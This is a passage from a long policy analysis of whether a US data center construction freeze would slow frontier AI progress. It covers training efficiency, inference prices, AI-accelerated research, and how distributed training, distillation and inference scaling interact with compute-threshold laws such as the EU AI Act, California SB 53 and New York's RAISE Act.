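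The slow years before 2026 may explain part of the sudden drop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use chips it already had for a series of larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

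If gw is right, much of the drop was a one-off, and the part that came from unused chips would be hard to repeat under a freeze. gw presents this only as the simplest explanation. OpenAI is more optimistic and considers an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

The curve's shape could also be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, progress in those years would look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

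Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use long outputs. A model could then get much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at long tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's loss curve, which falls over time as well.

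These later gains are large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared freely downloadable reasoning models whose pretrained versions had equal loss. Newer ones still did better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress would have continued without better pretraining. Some of that progress still required compute, for reinforcement learning and long answers. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' models.

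### The price of using models

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of training it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score and found that it falls about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

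This number is too high to use as the yearly gain in training efficiency. A 13-fold gain would mean that next year a developer could match the reference run with 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and none of the training studies found a gain close to that. The price of use also falls when companies distill large models into small ones, install faster chips or compete harder for customers. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition may be one reason the price drops fastest just after models first reach a given score. It falls 75-fold a year at that point and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

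Other ways of measuring give much smaller declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. But leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed that result by a factor of 1.6 a year, so the adjusted figure is uncertain.

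The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Under a freeze, a developer could move chips from inference to training if serving customers took less computing. But if newer models use the saved computing for longer answers, few chips become available for training.

### Whether efficiency can replace new chips

Better methods alone would bring much slower progress than better methods and growing compute together. With training compute growing about fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. If a freeze stopped the growth in compute and methods kept improving at the same rate, it would take almost two and a half years to achieve what used to take one. If methods improved twofold a year instead, it would take more than three years.

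Efficiency doesn't help a small developer catch up with a large one, either. Suppose one company has ten times as many chips as another and both learn of a method that halves the compute needed for training. The smaller company can now train a model it couldn't train before, but the larger one still has ten times its effective compute. If the method works better at scale, the gap widens. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, mixture-of-experts multiplies effective compute by only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that past progress in methods favored developers with more compute. The same would apply between countries if only one of them stopped building data centers.

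#### The compute that experiments use

Finding new methods also takes compute. Researchers usually have to train models to learn whether an idea works, and ideas that depend on scale need large tests. A hundred tests that each use 1% of the reference run's compute use as much in total as the run itself.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

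pace of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling the labor alone raises it by only 46%, because the researchers have to share the same chips. The exponents are rough, and the formula assumes that either input can always partly make up for a shortage of the other.

The formula implies that a developer that moved half of its experiment chips to a larger training run would continue its research at 73% of the previous pace. Methods that would have improved threefold in a year would instead improve about 2.2-fold.

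A freeze could slow research even if experiments kept all their chips. The world's AI chip capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. If experiments got a constant share of it, that growth alone would have sped up research 1.7-fold each year. Yet analysts usually describe the gain in efficiency as roughly steady, which suggests that improvements keep getting harder to find and that growing compute has made up for it. Under a freeze, improvements would presumably keep getting harder to find, but compute for experiments would grow only as fast as owners could replace old chips.

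### AI systems that do research

AI could make up for a shortage of compute for experiments by supplying far more research labor. By the same formula, doubling the pace of research with a fixed number of chips for experiments would take 3.5 times as much labor, and tripling it would take 7.4 times as much. No company could hire that many experts in a year or two, but AI systems might do that much work. They could also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or finding errors before a test is run.

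The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

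The size of the speedup is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even so, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

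Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI, putting its share below half after counting growth in the compute used for experiments. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up research. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but that does not rule out growth in experiment compute.

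It's also possible that AI had little to do with the speedup. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. In that case, its faster progress shows little about whether AI can replace experiment compute.

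Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a twofold speedup from more labor rules out the view that scarce experiment compute keeps extra labor from helping much. But he still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and that progress would slow if developers couldn't test new methods in ever larger runs.

Anthropic's experience can't settle this, because its supply of chips was growing fast during the period METR studied. Under a freeze, the company would also have to take computing from customers, experiments or training to run AI researchers, which use inference whenever they write code or plan an experiment.

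## Estimating how much training could continue without new buildings

Under a construction freeze, a developer could still link sites, train for longer, install better chips and find better methods. The gains multiply, provided that no gain is counted twice:

gain in training compute = sites × (1 − share lost in linking) × longer run × better chips

gain in effective compute = gain in training compute × better methods

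The estimate below is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast.

### The central case

Start with a single site that can finish the reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 4.5 months, the longest worthwhile run at recent growth rates. It needs about 214,000 H100s. The developer makes three changes:

- It links four such sites and loses 20% of their combined computing, which leaves 3.2 times as much as one site.
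- It trains for 8.5 months, the longest worthwhile run when spending doesn't grow. This gives 1.9 times as much computing.
- It replaces the H100s with chips that do twice as much computing per watt.

The product is 3.2 × 1.9 × 2, or about 12, so the run reaches 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the usual growth of fivefold a year, frontier runs would reach that size in about a year and a half. If the developer also has a year of improvements in methods, which triple effective compute, the run has 36 times the effective compute of the reference run.

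The 20% loss is a guess that falls between two results from earlier sections. Nvidia lost 4% when it split a synchronous run between two sites, and Epoch AI calculates that training eight separate copies with DiLoCo wastes about a third of the compute.

The figure of 36 is somewhat high, because the longer run has to start four months earlier, with methods about 1.4 times less efficient. If the developer can't adopt new methods during the run, the gain is closer to 25.

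After the upgrade, the four sites would have 1.7 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. That is about a quarter of what OpenAI would have at the end of 2026 if its fleet grew as Epoch AI expected. The hard part would be keeping so many chips on one run for eight and a half months.

### Low and high cases

In the low case, the law bans upgrades, as the federal bill probably would, and the developer needs all its other sites to serve customers, so it can expand training only by running longer on one site. Methods improve just twofold a year because researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

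In the high case, the government stops issuing permits but lets builders finish approved projects. The developer uses the equivalent of 20 starting sites, or 4.3 million H100s before any upgrade. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus alone to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting sites, or their equivalent | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Share lost in linking | 0 | 20% | 20% |
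| Gain from a longer run | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gain from better chips | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Training compute, relative to the reference run** | **1.9** | **12** | **about 60** |
| Time the usual trend takes to get there | 5 months | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Gain from a year of better methods | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Effective compute, relative to the reference run** | **about 4** | **36** | **about 180** |

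The high case has about 30 times the training compute of the low case, but at fivefold annual growth, compute increases by that much in about two years.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the central case at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Training compute, relative to the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting sites | 1 to 20 | 3.8 to 61 |
| Share lost in linking | 33% to 5% | 10 to 14 |
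| Length of the run | 4.5 to 10.9 months | 6.4 to 15.5 |
| Computing per watt | 1 to 3 times | 6.1 to 18 |

How much training could continue depends far more on the number of chips a developer can spare than on how well it links them. That number depends mainly on customer demand, the terms of the freeze and how much the developer is willing to pay.

Over several years, the rate at which methods improve matters even more, and estimates of it vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. At 60-fold, one year would raise the central case's effective compute to about 730 times the reference run's, and a freeze would hardly matter. The pretraining studies in the previous section mostly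 point to a two- to threefold gain a year, and even the difference between those two rates compounds to more than sevenfold over five years.

### Errors in adding up the routes

The same chips are easy to count twice, because those a developer moves from inference to training may already be part of one of the linked sites. Better chips help only where the old ones are inefficient. Colossus 2 already has Blackwell chips, so doubling its computing per watt would take about two more years of hardware progress. One developer can also gain computing capacity that another gives up, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI.

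Most of the 38 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction for 2027 could still open under a permit freeze. If all of it served AI, it could run about 50 million H100-equivalents, assuming Colossus 2's efficiency and a fifth more power for cooling. That is probably more than the whole world has today.

Local bans haven't stopped much planned data center capacity so far. They have delayed 2.3 gigawatts, only about a tenth of the capacity planned in places with moratoriums, according to a SemiAnalysis study reported by Tom's Hardware. That study left out the Texas permit freeze. *Data Center Moratorium or Ban* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At $41 billion per gigawatt, those projects would total only about 3 gigawatts.

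Another error is to treat one-off gains as continuing growth. A developer that has linked four sites needs sixteen to get the same gain again. It also can't keep extending its runs, because longer runs use older methods, which soon cancels out the benefit of the extra computing. It can keep replacing chips, which adds about 40% a year. The next table assumes that the developer links its sites and extends its runs in the first year and replaces all its chips every year.

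| Years after the freeze begins | Frozen central case | Usual trend (5-fold a year) | Slower trend (2.5-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 25 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 125 | 16 |
| 5 | 33 | 3,125 | 98 |

All figures are relative to the reference run. After five years, the frozen developer could train with 33 times as much compute as today, but on the usual trend it would have had almost a hundred times more than that. To measure the effect of a freeze, we have to compare it with what companies would otherwise have built, not with what they have now.

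#### What companies would have built anyway

Fivefold growth may not continue even without a freeze, so the last column uses the rate at which quarterly chip sales have been growing. If frontier training slowed to that rate, the freeze would make little difference for about three years and would leave the developer only a factor of three behind after five.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer to plan and build. Investors also prefer to expand in steps and check the returns on each step before paying for the next. Those returns are in doubt. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

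Even the current pace of construction is disputed. In February, Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that up to half of the projects due worldwide this year could be late, and that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, based on figures from the data firm Sightline Climate. Similar claims about the United States later spread widely, and SemiAnalysis rejected them in June. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, urge analysts to check the filings for each project instead. If many projects would have been late anyway, a freeze would delay less capacity.

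### The case that a freeze would slow AI

Whitfill and colleagues make the most precise version of this case. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows when either training compute or methods improve.
2. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. Methods therefore improve at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing.
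3. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that means the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Adding research staff to the model hardly changes this. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving the growth rate of compute still slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and then stopped growing, the time horizon would grow at about an eighth of its earlier pace under the same formula, entirely because of the growing staff. That is a long-run result, and methods would improve faster in the first years of a freeze.

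Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after compute growth slows.

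The evidence for the model is limited. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted over four orders of magnitude, though the curve flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, a slowdown in compute would cause even longer delays.

The main version of the model also assumes that research labor never limits progress, so adding AI researchers can't make up for missing chips in it. Its data end in 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic that METR mostly credits to AI. If METR is right about the cause, the model probably overstates the effect of a freeze.

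If many gains in efficiency appear only in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a freeze would also slow improvements in methods. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, estimates that efficiency at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 8 months in the usual estimate. At the slower rate, efficiency grew 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and nearly all of that growth came from the switch to transformers. If efficiency kept growing 1.9-fold a year, effective compute in the central case would be 23 times that of the reference run instead of 36 times. But runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP are a billion times smaller than the reference run, and methods may improve differently at that scale.

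Some opponents of a freeze also expect it to work. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier write that "pausing data centers is pausing AI". They object that a freeze would leave politicians to ration progress.

### The case that work would shift elsewhere

#### Software

To keep effective compute growing 15-fold a year with compute frozen, methods would have to improve about two and a half times as fast as now. Whether extra labor from AI researchers could achieve that with a fixed number of chips is uncertain. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights for labor and compute, it is:

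pace of progress = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labor and compute are measured relative to today, so the pace is 1 if neither changes. The number ρ determines how well labor and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, adding labor can't raise the pace above a certain ceiling.

| ρ | Highest possible pace with fixed compute | Labor needed to improve methods 15-fold a year |
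|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times today's | 7 times today's |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 13 times |
| −1 | 2 times | No amount is enough |

Forethought uses −0.2 as an example, and the other rows apply the same formula to less favorable values. A company might get seven times as much research labor from AI within a few years, in which case a freeze might not slow progress at all at −0.2, though it certainly would at −1. The calculation is optimistic about what today's labor could achieve, because it assumes that methods would keep improving threefold a year even if compute for experiments stopped growing.

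Researchers might also look for different methods under a freeze. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that capabilities would eventually stagnate if every new method worked only in larger runs. But it suggests that developers may have found so many of these methods because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a lasting limit on compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at a leading AI company.

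MacCarthy and Klaus expect developers to put more effort into useful applications if construction slows. Better applications could make AI more valuable to customers without larger training runs. They would also increase demand for inference, which could leave fewer chips for training.

#### Existing sites and neighboring districts

The central case is an argument that work would shift to existing sites. Under a permit freeze, a developer with spare chips could keep up with the usual trend for a year or more, and longer if it also had sites under construction.

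Developers facing local or state limits can build elsewhere. The think tank Brookings argues that moratoriums give communities time to negotiate but won't slow the national push to build data centers. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved just across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, concludes from such cases that the country needs a national moratorium. Both arguments concern limits that developers can avoid by moving a short distance, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a national freeze.

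#### Other countries

Kimball argues in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China* that construction would continue abroad but become slower and more expensive at home, so China would gain ground without having to speed up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly a rival could catch up. One country leads by six months and then stops advancing. The other continues its own research and learns from the leader's work, with that learning supplying 81% of its progress at first. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

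These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which the leader stops completely. A construction freeze would let American developers keep improving their models on existing chips, so a rival would take longer to catch up. But the advantage would shrink as the rival built more data centers. Gan also finds that a slowdown can leave the leader ahead but shorten the time a rival would later need to catch up.

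Construction abroad is also limited. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists permit backlogs, grid queues, too few power lines and equipment shortages among the obstacles in countries that struggle to attract data centers. Opposition is growing abroad too. Khanna (2026), in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, reports that more than 100 groups began two days of protests in 15 European countries on November 6, and that residents have also resisted projects in Chile and India. He expects the AI build-out to survive but become slower and more expensive. Under a US freeze, the projects most likely to move abroad quickly are those that can use a foreign site that already has power and permits.

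## What happens to rules based on compute

Governments can attach AI rules to buildings, chips, cloud services, a model's total training compute, or the company that develops it. Spreading a training run over many sites avoids most rules on buildings, but a compute threshold still applies because the total stays the same. However, a training run below the threshold can still produce a very capable model with better training methods and more compute when the model answers.

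| What the rule attaches to | Linking distant sites | Pooling many owners' computers | Better training methods | More computing at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings (permits, size limits) | Weakens it: small or existing sites can replace a large new one | Weakens it: the computers already have a home | Weakens it: the same site can train better models | Weakens it: small sites can produce answers |
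| Chips (export controls) | Leaves it mostly intact: the run needs as many chips | Weakens it somewhat: chips already sold can join | Weakens it: the same result takes fewer chips | Weakens it for a few hard tasks, not for mass use |
| Cloud services (customer checks) | Weakens it if providers don't compare records | Weakens it: private machines are outside the rule | Weakens it: more runs stay below the reporting level | Escapes it unless the checks also cover inference |
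| Total training compute (EU, California, New York) | Leaves the duty intact but makes violations harder to discover | Leaves the duty intact on paper, but it may be unclear who owes it | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| The developer (for example, its revenue) | Leaves it intact | Weakens it: a network may have little revenue | Leaves it intact if the duties cover all the developer's models | Leaves it intact on the same condition |

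### Chips and cloud services

Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to China. It has changed the performance limits and its licensing policy several times, but the controls still work by limiting how many advanced chips a buyer can get. Distributed training helps a country combine the chips it already has, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs.

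In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect export controls to stay relevant for this reason. They suggest the controls could also cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers, which even low-communication training needs.

Better methods weaken export controls more. If methods improve threefold in a year, a developer could then match the reference run by training on about 38,000 H100s for 8.5 months. A limit on shipments also doesn't stop a developer from renting chips in a third country, unless another rule covers cloud services.

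Rules on cloud services would make providers check who rents large amounts of computing, much as banks check their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that year, would have required checks only for customers who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. A developer could avoid such a check by renting a smaller amount from each of several providers. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit.

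Structuring would be awkward for a frontier run, though much easier for smaller ones. If providers had to report any customer who used 10²⁶ FLOP, the reference run would have to be split into at least 11 pieces to stay below that level. If the pieces rarely exchanged updates, the run would need about 1.5 times as much compute for the same quality, based on Epoch AI's estimate for eight copies, and therefore at least 16 pieces. Each piece would occupy up to 29,000 H100s for 100 days and cost up to $120 million at 2025 cloud rates. There may not be 16 providers with that much spare capacity, and any that had it would want to know who was paying.

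### What the threshold laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

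| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| H100s that would reach it in 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Known runs above it | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of all models with systemic risk | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same as California |
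| How it can change | The Commission can amend it | A state agency recommends changes every year from January 2027 | Yearly state reports can recommend changes from 2028 |

None of these thresholds depends on where the chips are. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers calculate training compute with the same hardware formula used for the reference run. A developer with several kinds of chips uses their average speed, and one that adds chips partway through calculates each period separately and adds the results.

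Suppose a developer splits the reference run equally among 20 small sites. Each site performs 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the state threshold. The developer has still trained one model with 10²⁷ FLOP, so its duties under all three laws are the same as if it had used one building.

Moving the run abroad doesn't help much either. The EU rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

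The Commission also closes some technical loopholes:

- Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a run's total.
- If a developer merges or averages several models, the training of all of them counts. The copies in a DiLoCo run therefore can't pass as separate small models.
- If a model generates private training data, the computing for that counts, including for data the developer throws away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count all 100.

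Developers have to estimate a run's total compute before they start pretraining and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. The system therefore relies mainly on developers to report themselves, and spreading out a run makes it harder to catch a developer that doesn't. Those that are caught now face more serious consequences, because since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

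#### Distilled and modified models

When a developer uses distillation, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. Suppose a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A teacher with 2 trillion active parameters, trained in the reference run, generates 500 billion of those tokens, which takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's official total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and excludes the 10²⁷ FLOP used to train the teacher. If the teacher generated all 10 trillion tokens, that alone would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the student well above the threshold.

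A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model from the reference run, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 98,000 H100s 100 days. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 1,000 H100s could do in 100 days.

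Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One percent of the reference run is 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the first limit but above the second. A company that used this much compute for fine-tuning could therefore avoid a provider's duties if the original developer had published its training compute. The largest developers no longer publish this figure, so the lower limit may often apply, unless the Commission expects companies to rely on outside estimates.

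#### Runs without a single developer

A decentralized run may have no obvious developer. The European Commission treats whoever puts a model on the market under their own name as the provider, so Covenant AI would probably be responsible for Covenant-72B in the EU. If a network released a model without such a company, regulators would have trouble deciding whom to contact.

New York's RAISE Act covers this case better than California's SB 53. In the bill text from the New York State Senate, a "person" who develops a frontier model can be a "group of persons acting in concert". The definitions in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contain no such phrase. But the RAISE Act's fines for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a network that gives its model away would probably not face them.

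For now, this problem is mostly theoretical. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of the state threshold. At the earlier growth rate of twentyfold a year, such runs would pass the EU threshold in about a year and the state threshold in less than two, but recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B already exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model a general-purpose model. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, though free open-source models are exempt from some of them.

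### Who can see and stop a run

Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers should distinguish distributed training from decentralized training. OpenAI distributed GPT-4.5's training across several sites, but one company still controlled the run and could be held responsible for it. INTELLECT-1's training was decentralized, with many contributors as well as many sites. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to help leading companies get around power shortages and stay ahead, while decentralized training would spread advanced AI to people who couldn't otherwise develop it.

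This wider access could weaken oversight. A government can stop an ordinary training run by giving orders to one company or a few data centers. But in a true peer-to-peer network, no central computer assigns the work, and the remaining machines reorganize when others drop out. No training network worked this way when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and Pluralis-8B still depended on its developer's own machines in 2026.

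A network like this could also run the finished model. Anyone can copy an openly released model, but serving it to many people normally takes a data center, which a government can find. If thousands of private machines shared the work, the government would have no such place to intervene. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, was developing software for this in 2025.

Runs that rarely exchange updates are also harder to detect. A cloud provider could look for customers that regularly send large amounts of data to the same outside addresses. But the machines in the INTELLECT-1 run exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern. Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up.

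They also see benefits in decentralized training. People and companies hold far more data than they are willing to give to AI developers, including conversations, security camera recordings and car data. In a decentralized run, each owner could train on its own data and share only the resulting model updates. Countries could cooperate on a model without sending their data across borders, and people who help build a model would depend less on a few large companies.

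Kryś and colleagues don't decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve. So far, decentralized models have remained far behind.

### Ball's case against thresholds and the reply

The AI policy writer Dean Ball made an early case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, soon after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024. He accepted thresholds as a temporary way to identify the next models from the four largest AI companies. But he thought that laws meant to last and impose real costs should not rely on them, for several reasons.

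As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers startups and other small developers. If lawmakers raise it to spare them, the rule misses small models that soon gain, through better methods, the abilities that worried lawmakers in large ones. Ball pointed out that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Reasoning models made this problem worse, because small models got better results when given more time to answer.

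Ball added that developers could split a run among data centers. He called this "decentralized training", though most of his examples involve a single developer. In his view, if customer checks applied only above a threshold, anyone who wanted to avoid them would know exactly how small to make each piece. He admitted that nobody knew whether a run could combine different owners' data centers or different types of chips. The run on three public supercomputers has since done both, though with a clear loss of quality.

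Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, consider the fears about splitting runs exaggerated. They explain why in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*:

- Only about a dozen companies own enough computing for a frontier run, even if they use several sites. A government can track their chip purchases without finding every building.
- Companies that rent out computing know who their large customers are. If they shared this information, a developer couldn't hide by renting a little from each.
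- Building data centers in secret would be difficult, and connecting them would take large amounts of new fiber that outsiders could see.

The point about ownership remains strong because five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a construction freeze would make it harder for anyone else to catch up. The point about fiber is weaker because developers can often use cables already in the ground, and low-communication training needs little of their capacity.

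Heim and Pilz's argument may also weaken as reinforcement learning grows, because developers can spread it across sites more easily than pretraining. SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly count reinforcement learning toward total compute, but developers could run it at small sites that outsiders would have little reason to watch.

Heim and Pilz are probably right that governments can identify frontier developers, at least for now. But this doesn't address Ball's objection that a fixed FLOP threshold will increasingly apply to the wrong models.

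### More computing at answer time

Developers can improve models by spending more computing on each answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that increasing inference tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pretraining three- to tenfold. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computing per answer. No current law based on a compute threshold would treat the smaller model as a frontier model.

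That example is within the range of the estimate but depends on the gain continuing through four tenfold increases. At the low end, each tenfold increase gives a threefold gain, so four give an 81-fold gain, and the model would match one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still below the state threshold. Ord notes that performance often levels off after a few tenfold increases, and that pushing past that point takes substantial research.

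Someone with a few hundred difficult questions could easily afford to use this loophole. Training a model with 60 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from that model normally takes 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so an answer using 10,000 times as much compute takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸. One H100 would need about 50 minutes to produce it at 40% utilization, which is generous for inference, and renting the chip for that long would cost about $1.40 at 2025 cloud rates. A service giving a billion such answers a day would need about 35 million H100s, nearly all the AI computing capacity in the world.

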